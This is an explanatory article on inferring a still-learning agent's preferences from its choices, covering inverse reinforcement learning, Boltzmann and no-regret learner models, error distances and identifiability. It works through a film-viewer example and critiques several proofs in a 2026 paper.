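# Inferring Preferences from an Agent That Is Still Learning: What No-Regret and Boltzmann Models Guarantee

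## What is the problem of inferring preferences from someone who is still learning?

Preference inference is the task of working out what an agent wants by watching what it does. Economists have long done it with workers and car buyers, and machine-learning researchers do it with drivers, robot operators and software users. Nearly all of their methods assume that the agent already knows how to get what it wants, but people often don't. Someone new to a city or a music service spends a while finding out what is there, and some of her choices during that time are experiments. Research on this problem describes a *learner*, who chooses, receives rewards and improves, and a *predictor*, who sees the choices but not the rewards and has to estimate the rewards from the choices.

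### Twenty evenings of films

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) motivates the problem with a film recommender whose user samples several genres before she settles on thrillers. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the service offers thrillers, comedies, dramas and documentaries. Over twelve evenings the viewer tries each genre three times, and on the next eight she watches thrillers. The service now has a record of 11 thrillers and 3 films of each other genre, but no ratings.

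How much more does she like thrillers than comedies? A common approach treats her as a settled but noisy chooser: she knows her tastes, and she picks the genres she likes better more often, without always picking the best one. The usual formula for such a chooser is the *Boltzmann policy*, also known as softmax. It makes the probability of each option proportional to exp(β × R), where R is the option's reward (a number for how much she likes it) and β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at very large β she almost always takes the best. Dividing the probability of a thriller by the probability of a comedy gives

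P(thriller) / P(comedy) = exp(β × [R(thriller) − R(comedy)]).

The observed ratio is 11/3, so for a given β the difference in reward is ln(11/3)/β, or about 1.30/β. If β is 1, thrillers are worth 1.3 units more than comedies, and if β is 2, they are worth 0.65 more.

It also has nothing behind it. She watched three comedies because she was trying everything three times, and she would have watched three whether she found comedies slightly worse than thrillers or unbearable. The trouble shows if the service repeats the calculation as the evenings go by:

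| After evening | Thrillers | Each other genre | Inferred difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 16 | 7 | 3 | 0.85/β |
| 20 | 11 | 3 | 1.30/β |
| 100, if she keeps to thrillers | 91 | 3 | 3.41/β |

Her taste never changes in this example, but the estimate rises, and it would keep rising for as long as she kept watching thrillers.

Counting also discards the order of the evenings, which contains the evidence of learning. If someone shuffled her twenty choices at random, thrillers would fill the last eight places about once in 760 shuffles. The service might reasonably drop the first twelve evenings as a trial period, but the remaining eight are all thrillers, so the formula has a zero in the denominator and returns an infinite difference. Those eight evenings support only the conclusion that thrillers are her favourite. On a scale from 0 to 1, she might put thrillers at 0.9 and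 everything else at either 0.85 or 0.1. A viewer who has finished sampling and takes the best genre every night would make the same choices in both cases.

### Actions, states and values

Each genre is called an *action*, and the *reward function* R assigns a number to each action. The predictor is trying to infer the true reward function, R*. An action's *gap* is how much less reward it gives than the best action. If thrillers are the best genre at 0.9 and comedies are worth 0.7, comedies have a gap of 0.2. The viewer's problem is *stateless* because she faces the same four choices every evening, whatever she did before. Researchers also call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts.

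Often a choice changes what comes next. Say the viewer has two evenings left on her subscription. A stand-alone film is worth 0.5 to her. The first episode of a certain series is worth only 0.3, but the second episode, which she can't follow without the first, is worth 0.9. Her *state* is her current situation, here the number of evenings left and whether she has seen the first episode. A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The *action-value* Q*(s, a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards:

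Q*(s, a) = R*(s, a) + the expected value of the best Q* available in the next state.

This comes to 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 for the first episode and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 for the film, so she should start the series. An observer who ignored the second evening would conclude that she enjoys the dull episode more than the film.

A *Markov decision process* is the general model of such problems. It consists of states, actions, a reward function and a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state based only on the present state and action. Most versions add a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. Rawat and Rust (2026) use β for the discount factor in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the economic and machine-learning literatures. This β is unrelated to the rationality parameter above.

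### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns high reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function from behaviour. Stuart Russell set out the task in *Learning agents for uncertain environments* (1998) as finding the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first algorithms in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for an agent whose observed behaviour is optimal.

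Inferring an agent's reward function is more useful than copying its behaviour because the reward can also predict what the agent would do in situations where no one has watched it. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application, in Google Maps. Its developers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Economists want the reward for a similar reason. A government that has taxed new cars heavily for decades can't observe how buyers would respond to a low tax, but it can estimate what buyers value and compute the response.

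Few researchers require the agent to be exactly optimal. The Boltzmann policy is the most common way to allow for error. Economists reach the same formula without assuming error, by supposing that the chooser responds to things the observer can't see, so her choices only look random. Most versions still assume that the agent's policy does not change over the period of observation, which Giles and Chan (2020) call stationarity in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*. The film viewer violates this assumption because her policy changes on the thirteenth evening.

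### Why even a settled agent does not reveal its full reward

Preferences would be hard to infer even if the agent had finished learning, because a perfect record of a perfect agent's behaviour does not determine its reward function. Russell noted this in 1998. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), Rudolf Kalman had observed the same for optimal control in 1964. The simplest example is a reward function that gives every action the same number. Every policy is then optimal, so this reward function fits any behaviour.

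Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish ambiguities that no observation of an optimal agent can remove from those that come from watching it in only one environment. The constant reward belongs to the first group, as do changes of zero point and unit. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying a reward function by a positive number and adding a constant to every entry leaves the same policies optimal in every environment. The agent collects the added constant whatever it does, and the multiplier only changes the unit. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 therefore create the same incentives as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh regard this ambiguity as superficial, which seems right for an optimal agent. For a Boltzmann agent the unit does matter, because doubling all the rewards at a fixed β makes it favor the better options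 more strongly. But the choice frequencies reveal only the product of β and the reward gap, so every estimate in the table above is divided by β.

The more damaging ambiguity is that many different reward functions share one optimal policy. Cao and colleagues construct such functions simply, by assigning any positive reward to the action the agent was seen to prefer in each state and zero to all the others. In the film case, any reward function that gives thrillers the highest reward has the same optimal policy. If each genre's reward is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, learning the favourite rules out three quarters of the possible reward functions but doesn't distinguish among the rest. The remaining functions imply different recommendations if the service loses its thrillers.

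A noisy agent reveals more about its reward than a noiseless one. Cao and colleagues analyse an agent that receives a bonus for keeping its choices random, so its best policy is a softmax. With *n* states and *k* actions, the reward function contains *n* × *k* unknown numbers. The policy supplies only *n* × (*k* − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one, which leaves one free number per state. With a single state and four genres, a fully known softmax policy would fix all the differences between genres (given β) and leave only a harmless constant unknown. With ten states and four actions, it would leave ten free numbers out of forty. These matter more, because the observer can no longer tell how much of an action's appeal comes from its immediate reward and how much from the states it leads to. Cao and colleagues call separating the two the fundamental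 challenge of the field. They show that observing the same agent under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant.

### Watching during learning

All of this concerns an agent that has finished learning. One open question in Russell's 1998 paper is whether an observer could determine the reward function while the agent is still learning.

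An observer can't always wait until an agent has finished learning. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, point to settings with several agents, where each has to cooperate or compete with the others before any of them has become an expert. They also see a benefit in early observation. A driver learning a new circuit gets into situations, some of them dangerous, that an expert never enters, and the way she handles them helps to show which ones are worth avoiding. Giles and Chan add more everyday examples. A listener may not know how much she enjoys a kind of music until she has heard it, and people whom researchers hire to label images may misunderstand the instructions at first. When Giles and Chan simulated an observer that mistook such a learner for an agent that had finished learning, it inferred the reward poorly.

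Work on this question began in earnest around 2019. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps a person with a bandit problem and sees which options she picks but not the rewards she receives. The paper focuses on how to help her rather than on recovering her reward function as an end in itself. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues) does try to recover the reward function, assuming that the observed agent's policy improves over time.

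### The predictor and the learner

Abdel Sadek and colleagues, including Russell, returned to the question in 2026 with a setting designed for proving results. The learner and the environment interact for a single episode of T rounds, without restarts or discounting. Round t goes as follows.

1. The learner finds itself in state sₜ. It remembers every state it has visited, every action it has taken and every reward it has received.
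2. The predictor produces an estimate, using only the states and actions of the earlier rounds.
3. The learner takes an action aₜ and receives the reward R*(sₜ, aₜ). The predictor sees the action and never sees the reward.
4. The environment moves to the next state according to its transition rule.

Step 2 yields an estimated reward function, Rₜ, in the stateless case and an estimated action-value function, Qₜ, when there are states. Q* is a sensible target because, as in the series example, a good learner chooses actions by their total value rather than their immediate reward.

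On evening 13, the viewer remembers twelve films and how much she enjoyed each. The service has only seen her watch three films from each genre, so it must give an estimate with no grounds for ranking one genre above another. By evening 14 it has seen her choose a fourth thriller, which is its first hint of what she prefers. Its errors add up over all the evenings, so the early ones count, but its average error can still be low if the later ones shrink. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use several measures of error, some of which require the service to identify only her favourite genre, while others require it to estimate how much more she enjoys one genre than another, for every pair. The researchers also show that the problem is equivalent if the service gives only one estimate, at the end of the episode.

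The setting is simpler than the film example because R* always returns the same number for the same action in the same state. If films worked this way, the viewer would learn all she needs to know about comedies from watching one. In practice, her enjoyment would vary from evening to evening, which is a good reason to try a genre three times. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether their results carry over to random rewards.

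To infer rewards from choices, the predictor needs an assumption about how the learner's behaviour depends on what it wants. A record of the films a viewer watched doesn't reveal her preferences by itself, because she could have picked them by rolling a die or set out to watch what she hated. Abdel Sadek and colleagues work with two alternative assumptions.

A *no-regret learner* may start badly, but the total reward it loses compared with the best fixed behaviour grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average loss per round goes to zero. The assumption covers many learning algorithms because it limits how much reward the learner loses without specifying how the learner chooses. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses "regret" differently. It models people as stating preferences between two short stretches of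 behaviour according to how far each falls short of optimal.

A *Boltzmann learner* picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × its current estimate of the action's value), and its estimates approach the true values over time. At any fixed β, it keeps taking the worse actions, each at a long-run rate that depends on how much worse it is.

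## When does a predicted reward count as correct?

Suppose the film viewer's true rewards are 1 for thrillers, 0.9 for comedies and 0 for documentaries, and the service predicts 1, 0 and 0. It has found her favourite genre, so its recommendations will be perfect while it has thrillers to offer. But it has badly underrated comedies, which she likes almost as much. Whether this is a good prediction depends on how one measures the error, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues use three main measures.

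### Three distances

Each distance compares the true reward R* with the predictions R₁, …, R_T and adds up the errors over T rounds. The *best-response distance* is the reward someone would lose by acting on the predictions. If a* is the best action and aₜ′ is the action with the highest predicted reward in round t, then

D_BR = Σₜ [R*(a*) − R*(aₜ′)].

In the example both actions are thrillers, so the distance is 0.

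The *KL distance* compares choice probabilities. It turns each reward function into a Boltzmann policy with the same β, which gives probabilities p*(a) for the truth and pₜ(a) for the prediction, and adds up the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them:

D_KL = Σₜ Σₐ pₜ(a) log[pₜ(a) / p*(a)].

With β = 1, the true rewards give thrillers, comedies and documentaries probabilities of 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16, while the predicted rewards give them 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The divergence is about 0.08 per round. Swapping pₜ and p* would change this number. With the order used here, the penalty is heaviest when the prediction favours actions that are poor under the true reward.

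The *largest-error distance* looks at the rewards themselves:

D_∞ = Σₜ maxₐ |R*(a) − Rₜ(a)|.

This seems to be 0.9 per round in the example, because of the comedies, but that figure depends on where zero falls on each scale.

### Why rewards need a common zero

Choices don't reveal the zero point of a reward function. Adding 5 to every predicted reward would leave the best-response and KL distances unchanged, but could raise the largest-error distance by up to 5 per round. To prevent this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues require the true and predicted rewards to have the same sum, σ. The simplest choice is σ = 0, which means subtracting each reward function's average from its values. The true rewards become (0.37, 0.27, −0.63) and the predicted rewards become (0.67, −0.33, −0.33). The errors are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3, so the largest-error distance is 0.6 per round.

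Economists often set the reward of a reference action, such as doing nothing, to zero instead. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) treats both conventions as cases of one rule, which fixes a weighted average of the rewards in each state. The choice of convention affects the reported error, so figures from papers with different conventions aren't comparable. In the example, the largest error is 0.9 again with any of the three genres as the reference. The error in the difference between two rewards doesn't depend on the convention and is at most twice the largest error.

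### Adding states

When the problem has states and the predictor estimates action-values, the best-response distance compares the best policy's expected total reward over the whole episode with the expected total from following, in each round, the policy that is best according to that round's prediction. The distance therefore includes all the reward lost when an early mistake leads to bad states.

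For the other two distances, the predictor's error in each state gets a weight of

vₜ(s) = √(N(s) / (t − 1)),

where N(s) is the number of earlier rounds the learner spent in state s. After 100 rounds, a state with 25 visits has a weight of 0.5, a state with one visit has 0.1, and a state with none has 0. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that this is fair because the predictor has had little chance to learn about rarely visited states. Weighting by the plain share of visits would be harsher on rare states, and would give the state with one visit only 0.01. The square root also suits the statistics: the sampling error in observed choice frequencies shrinks like 1/√N(s), so multiplying it by the weight gives the same figure for every visited state. One side effect is that the weights can add up to more than 1. Four states with 25 visits each have a combined weight of 2.

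The predicted and true action-values must also have the same sum in every state. This is a strong requirement because it removes any information about which states are better to be in.

### What the prediction is for

If the thrillers leave the catalogue, the service predicts a reward of 0 for both remaining genres and has no basis for choosing between them. Each time it picks a documentary, the viewer loses 0.9. A best-response distance of 0 is enough if the service only wants to play her favourite from an unchanged catalogue. It needs the order of the other genres to name a second choice, and the sizes of the differences to decide how much to pay for the rights to more thrillers or whether one thriller makes up for two documentaries.

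Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, count data as good enough for a given use if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same answer. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, replace this pass-or-fail test with a loss defined for each use. They choose the answer with the smallest worst-case loss over all the reward functions that fit the data.

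Suppose the service knows only that thrillers are the viewer's favourite and that all her rewards lie between 0 and 1. Recommending from the full catalogue has a worst-case loss of 0. She could prefer thrillers to comedies by anything from 0 to 1, so the safest estimate is 0.5, which could be off by 0.5. If thrillers are unavailable, the safest policy is the coin flip, which has a worst-case average loss of 0.5.

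In Lazzati and Metelli's demonstration, a simulated person preferred one policy to another by 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the possible values of this preference still ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. Choosing the midpoint, 0.2, limited the error to at most 0.82. The usual practice of picking any reward function that fits the data would have allowed an error up to twice as large.

### One prediction or one every round

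A service may need only a single prediction at the end. Abdel Sadek and colleagues score that prediction as T times its distance from the truth, which puts it on the same scale as a total over T rounds. They also show how to convert a method for one task into a method for the other.

Suppose a method predicts every round and its total error is at most f(T). It can produce a single prediction by submitting the one from a randomly chosen round (Proposition 7). The expected error of that prediction is the average over all T rounds, so it is still at most f(T). The method can average its predictions instead of choosing one at random if the distance is *convex*, meaning that the averaged prediction is never further from the truth than the separate predictions are on average. The largest-error distance is convex.

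Averaging the predictions can fail under the best-response distance. Acting on the predictions (1, 0, 0.9) and (0, 1, 0.9) would give the viewer losses of 0 and 0.1. Their average is (0.5, 0.5, 0.9), which ranks documentaries first and gives her a loss of 1. Proposition 8 instead uses a vote, submitting the action that ranked first in the most rounds. With m actions, the winner ranked first in at least T/m rounds, so its loss times T/m is at most f(T). The final score is therefore at most m × f(T).

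The KL distance isn't convex in the predicted rewards either, though the paper doesn't mention this. If two actions are equally good and β = 10, predicting that they are equal gives a distance of 0, and predicting that their rewards differ by 1 gives a distance of 0.69. The average of these distances is 0.35, but averaging the two predictions gives a reward difference of 0.5 and a distance of 0.65. The distance is convex in the predicted choice probabilities, so the predictor can avoid this problem by averaging those instead and taking logarithms to turn them back into rewards.

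The other direction works by rerunning the end-of-episode method every round on the record so far (Proposition 9). After t rounds its error is at most f(t)/t, so the errors over T rounds sum to at most f(T) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T), or roughly f(T) log T. When f(T) grows like a power T^α, with α between 0 and 1, a constant of about 1/α replaces the logarithm. For f(T) = √T and 10,000 rounds, the final score is at most 100 and the total over all rounds is at most 199, whereas the general bound f(T) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T) would give 979.

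All these proofs treat the distance as a fixed function of one prediction, which it is in the stateless case. With states, the visit weights change every round and the best-response distance depends on the whole sequence of policies, so the conversions would need further argument.

### What one distance implies about another

If the largest error is small, the other two distances must be small too. When no predicted reward is off by more than ε, the action with the highest predicted reward is at most 2ε worse than the best action, because its reward can be overestimated by ε and the best action's underestimated by ε. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has a version of this bound for problems with states and a discount factor γ, where the factor of 2 becomes 2/(1 − γ).

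For the KL distance, the divergence in each round is at most (β²/2) × ε². This bound isn't in the 2026 paper, but it follows from Taylor's theorem. The divergence between two Boltzmann policies equals half the variance of β(R* − R) under some Boltzmann policy between them, and a quantity between −βε and βε has a variance of at most β²ε². In the film example, the bound is 0.18 and the true figure is 0.08. Because the bound squares the error, small errors add little to the KL distance. If the largest error in round t is 1/√t, the errors add up to about 199 over 10,000 rounds, but with β = 1 the KL distance is at most 4.9.

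Proposition 4 states that if the KL distance is at most f(T), the best-response distance is O(f(T)), meaning at most a constant times f(T). The printed proof doesn't establish this. It reduces the problem to a single prediction with a divergence of f(T)/T per round, then uses Pinsker's inequality to show that no action's probability is off by more than √(f(T)/(2T)). The reward lost by taking the wrong action is roughly proportional to this error, so the loss is of order √(f(T)/T) per round and √(T × f(T)) over T rounds. This total is larger than f(T) whenever f(T) grows more slowly than T.

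No proof can remove the square root in general. Suppose two actions have a true gap of 0.1, β = 1, and the predictor always rates the worse action very slightly above the better one for 10,000 rounds. The true policy chooses the better action 52.5 percent of the time and the worse one 47.5 percent, while the predicted policy is almost exactly even. The KL divergence is about 0.00125 per round, or 12.5 in total, but anyone who always takes the action predicted to be better loses 0.1 per round, or 1,000 in total. The example extends to any number of rounds T if the gap is T^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for T = 10,000. The total KL divergence is then about √T/8, while the total loss is T^(3/4).

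If the gap g stays fixed as T grows, the loss bound is again linear in f(T). With two actions, each round in which the predictor ranks them in the wrong order adds at least log cosh(βg/2) to the KL distance, which is about β²g²/8 when βg is small. This limits the number of such rounds, and each adds g to the loss, so the total loss is at most about 8 × f(T)/(β²g). For β = 1, the multiplier on f(T) is about 8 when the gap is 1, 80 when it is 0.1 and 800 when it is 0.01. Proposition 4 therefore holds for any one reward function with a clear best action, but no single constant works for all of them. If the gaps aren't known in advance, the guaranteed rate is only √(T × f(T)). This is still useful because the average loss per round goes to zero whenever f(T)/T does.

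The KL distance penalises errors so lightly because it measures the loss of an agent that gets a bonus for keeping its choices random. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) studies such agents and gives a formula for what they lose by optimising the wrong reward. For a single choice, the formula reduces to the KL divergence divided by β. An agent that already chooses almost evenly between two options loses little if someone swaps them. In the two-action example it loses 0.00125 per round, while an agent that always takes the option it believes is best loses 0.1.

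### Rewards in a new environment

Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that someone predicting a reward function may want it to still lead to good behaviour when optimised in a different environment. When the environment has states, even a prediction with zero error on all three distances can fail to do this.

The earlier viewer has two evenings left, and her action-values tonight are 1.2 for starting the series and 1.0 for a film. If the service loses the second episode, she will face the same choices tomorrow whatever she watches tonight, so she should watch the film. The service can work this out from her true action-values by subtracting the best value available tomorrow after each choice: 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3 for the episode and 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the film.

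But the normalised values average zero in each state. Tonight's become 0.1 for the episode and −0.1 for the film. Tomorrow's best is 0.2 if she has started the series and 0.1 if she hasn't. Subtracting tomorrow's best from tonight's values now gives −0.1 for the episode and −0.2 for the film, so the service recommends the episode and she loses 0.2. The reward inferred for the first episode includes some of the value of being ready for the second. The service could correct this if a film were known to be worth the same to her in every state, but the general model allows an action's reward to differ from state to state.

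Researchers call this ambiguity *potential shaping*. It gives the agent a bonus for entering a state and takes the bonus back when the agent leaves. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for an agent that is also rewarded for acting randomly, in a fixed environment, the only other ambiguity is in the rewards for situations the agent never reaches. Potential shaping does no harm while the environment and the discount factor stay the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that every reward function that fits the behaviour then gives the same difference in value between any two policies.

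In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) designed a family of distances that ignore the harmless ambiguities. A STARC distance first removes potential shaping, then rescales both reward functions to the same size and compares them. Without these steps, a reward function can be very far from the same function multiplied by two, even though both rank all policies identically, and two tiny reward functions can be very close even though they rank policies in opposite orders. In the common version, which runs from 0 to 1, 0 means that the two reward functions rank policies the same way, 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders, and 0.5 means that the rankings are roughly unrelated (*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, 2024).

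The film prediction scores 0.46 on this scale, even though its best-response distance is 0. STARC distances track the worst loss from *any* change of policy that looks harmless under the predicted reward, and one such change is to replace all the comedies with documentaries. Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance bounds this loss from above and below, up to constant factors. In their tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the reward actually lost, compared with 0.78 for each of two earlier measures. The distance is computed for one transition rule, so a low score in one environment is no guarantee for another, and a new rule requires a new calculation.

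Villin and colleagues bound the loss in the new environment directly. They assume an expert that has finished learning and has a known noise level, and they let the observer choose which environments to watch it in. Their bound has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect behaviour in any of the observed ones, so more demonstrations in the same environments don't reduce it. In simulations with 100 demonstrations, an observer that stayed in one environment had a worst-case loss of 0.18 across 1,000 unseen environments, compared with 0.03 for one that cycled through ten dissimilar environments. In a separate test, their selection method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that no square it could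 reach was worth more than the others.

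## What does the no-regret assumption alone let a predictor infer?

A no-regret learner eventually earns, on average, as much as someone who knew the best behaviour from the start. If she faces the same choices every round, this assumption is enough for a predictor to work out what to recommend. It reveals little about how strongly she prefers one option to another. When her choices change her situation, even the recommendation can be badly wrong.

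### Regret in a repeated choice

Suppose the film viewer values thrillers at 0.9, comedies at 0.7, dramas at 0.5 and documentaries at 0.1. Trying all four genres once costs her 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.4 compared with watching four thrillers, so her twelve evenings of sampling cost 4.2. This is her *regret*. In a stateless problem with best action a*, regret after T rounds is

Reg(T) = T × R*(a*) − Σₜ R*(aₜ).

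Her total regret never falls, but her average regret per evening drops from 0.35 after twelve evenings to 0.21 after twenty, and to 0.042 after a hundred if she keeps to thrillers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a learner f(T)-no-regret if Reg(T) ≤ f(T), and no-regret if this holds for some f that grows more slowly than T. A learner with a regret of √T is therefore no-regret. She loses an average of 0.1 per round over the first 100 rounds and 0.001 over the first million.

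The no-regret condition only limits how regret grows in the long run, so no record of twenty evenings can violate it. To draw numerical conclusions from the condition, a predictor has to assume a particular f.

### Regret when choices have consequences

When the environment has states, the learner draws each action from a policy that may change from round to round. Her regret is the best policy's expected total reward over the episode minus her own. The best policy is run separately from the first round, so it never has to recover from a bad situation that her actions caused.

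Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, named this *policy regret*. The older definition keeps the learner's history fixed and compares the reward in each round with what a different action would have earned at that point. The two definitions can give different results even in the two-evening series example. Suppose the viewer watches a stand-alone film on both evenings. The film was better than the dull first episode on the first evening, and she couldn't have followed the second episode on the second, so she has no regret by the older definition. But starting the series would have earned her 1.2 in total instead of 1.0, so her policy regret is 0.2.

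Arora and colleagues show that the older measure can give perverse results. A player might discover an action that makes its opponent punish every option equally on the next round, and then repeat that action forever. The player does terribly, but its regret stops growing because the alternatives it is compared with do just as badly.

Policy regret doesn't have this flaw, but no player can keep it low in every environment. For any player, Arora and colleagues construct an environment in which it grows in proportion to T. They pick an action y that the player takes in the first round with some probability p above zero. Every later loss is 1 if the player began with y, and 0 otherwise. The player's expected loss is then about pT, while someone who always took another action would lose nothing. By the older definition the player has no regret, since nothing it does after the first round changes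 its losses. So assuming that a learner has low policy regret partly means assuming something about her environment, or about what she knew before she started.

### Copying the last action

In the stateless case, a very simple predictor does almost as well as the learner. In the first round it guesses. In every later round it predicts a reward of 1 for the action the learner has just taken and 0 for all the others. Anyone acting on this prediction repeats her last action, one round late. If b is the first guess, the best-response distance is

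D_BR = [R*(a*) − R*(b)] + Σₜ₌₂ᵀ [R*(a*) − R*(aₜ₋₁)].

Rewards are between 0 and 1, so the first term is at most 1. The sum is the learner's regret over her first T − 1 rounds, which is at most f(T). The total is therefore at most 1 + f(T), which is the paper's Proposition 3.

For the film viewer, the worst first guess is a documentary, which gives a loss of 0.8. Copying her twelve evenings of sampling adds 4.2, and from evening 14 onwards the service recommends a thriller every time, so the total loss is 5.0. This result does extend to random rewards. If R*(a) is the average reward of action a, the same proof bounds the expected loss by the same sum.

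Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask whether their bounds are tight. This one is tight to within a factor of about two if it has to hold for every reward function. Suppose there are two actions, 10,000 rounds and f(T) = √T, and the learner always takes the first action. Her regret is 0 if that action is better by 0.01 per round, and 100 if it is worse by 0.01, which the assumption still allows. The predictor sees the same record in both cases, so whichever action it recommends in a given round loses 0.01 in one of them. Over the episode it must lose at least 50 in one of the two cases, against a bound of 101.

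When the gap is larger, a predictor can do much better than the learner by counting the learner's actions. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2018) studies a "free rider" who always takes the action the learner has taken most often, without seeing the learner's rewards. The free rider errs only if the learner has taken the best action in at most half of the rounds, which means the learner's regret after t rounds is at least Δt/2, where Δ is the gap between the best action and the runner-up. If the learner's regret is at most √t and Δ is 0.2, this can't happen once t passes 100. From then on the free rider always picks the best action, while a predictor that copies the learner's last action errs every time the learner experiments.

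With random rewards, Jung and colleagues prove that the free rider's total expected loss stays below a constant, however long the episode. The result requires the learner's regret to be low with high probability, not only in expectation. In their counterexample, a learner divides her time into epochs, each three times as long as the last. At the start of epoch *j* she gives up with probability 1/3^j and spends the whole epoch on whichever action looks worst. This adds about the same amount to her expected regret in every epoch, so her expected regret grows only like log T. But when she does give up, the worst-looking action soon becomes her most frequent one, and the free rider follows her. The free rider's expected loss therefore grows like log T instead of staying below a constant. The paper puts this loss at order T because its calculation leaves out the 1/3^j chance of giving up.

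A prediction of 1 for the genre of last night's film and 0 for every other genre is a recommendation in the form of a reward function, so neither method estimates preferences in any ordinary sense.

### Why the gaps stay hidden

Suppose there are m actions and the learner takes the first one in every round. She has zero regret whether all the actions are equally good, with rewards (1/m, …, 1/m), or only the first is any good, with rewards (1, 0, …, 0). The predictor sees the same record in both cases, so it has to make the same predictions. Fixing the sum of the rewards doesn't help tell the cases apart, because both sets add up to 1.

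Call the two reward functions R₁ and R₂. By the triangle inequality, the distance from a prediction to R₁ plus its distance to R₂ is at least the distance between R₁ and R₂. Adding this up over T rounds, the predictor's total error must be at least

(T/2) × (distance between R₁ and R₂)

for one of the two. Under the largest-error distance, R₁ and R₂ are 1 − 1/m apart. With four genres, that means an error of at least 0.375 per evening, or 375 over 1,000 evenings. The best the service can do is to predict a point halfway between them, (0.625, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125), and be off by exactly 0.375 whichever is true.

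This is Proposition 2, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove slightly differently. They first prove the result for the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared errors (Lemma 1). They then extend it to the largest error by claiming that the Euclidean distance never exceeds the largest error, but it can be up to √m times as large. The mistake is harmless, because m doesn't grow with T and the triangle inequality works directly for either distance.

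Proposition 1 makes the same claim for the KL distance, but its printed proof has a gap. The proof uses an inequality under which two policies that are far apart have a large divergence, but applies it to Lemma 1, which is about rewards that are far apart. Rewards can be far apart even when their policies are close. With β = 1, the reward functions (5, −5) and (10, −10) differ by 5 in each entry, but their Boltzmann policies differ by less than 0.0001.

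Comparing the Boltzmann policies for R₁ and R₂ directly fills the gap. The policy for R₁ takes the first action with probability 1/m. The policy for R₂ takes it with probability e^β/(e^β + m − 1). Let d be the difference:

d = e^β/(e^β + m − 1) − 1/m.

The predicted policy also gives the first action some probability. If that probability is x away from the first of these values and y away from the second, then x + y is at least d. By Pinsker's inequality, the two divergences are at least 2x² and 2y², and 2x² + 2y² is at least (x + y)². The divergences therefore add up to at least d² per round, so under one of the two reward functions the KL distance over T rounds is at least T × d²/2. With four actions and β = 1, d is 0.225, which gives a lower bound of about 0.025 per round, or 25 over 1,000 rounds.

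This argument requires β > 0. The proposition omits this condition, although the paper's definition of β allows zero. At β = 0 all Boltzmann policies are the same, so every prediction is perfect. For small β the floor is still proportional to T but very low, about 0.00018 per round at β = 0.1.

All of this covers problems with states too, since a bandit is a problem with only one state.

### Does a constant player count as a learner?

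An agent that always takes the same action can meet Abdel Sadek and colleagues' definition of no-regret, even though it isn't learning much. As the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) points out, an algorithm that always chooses arm 1 has no way to know whether arm 2 is better. A viewer who watches only thrillers has no regret if thrillers are her favourite, but if she would have preferred documentaries, her average regret never shrinks. She meets the definition in the first case because it considers only her true rewards, whereas a bandit algorithm is usually expected to have low regret whatever the rewards turn out to be.

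The objection is fair, but a stricter definition doesn't help the predictor. When each action always gives the same reward, a learner can try each of the m actions once, in a fixed order, and then take the best one forever. Her regret is at most m − 1 for every reward function with values between 0 and 1, and no definition could reasonably require much less. Her choices depend only on which action is best. With four genres, she behaves identically under the reward functions (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and (1, 0, 0, 0), which differ by 0.6 in the first entry. By the same argument, the predictor's largest error averages at least 0.3 per round under one of them.

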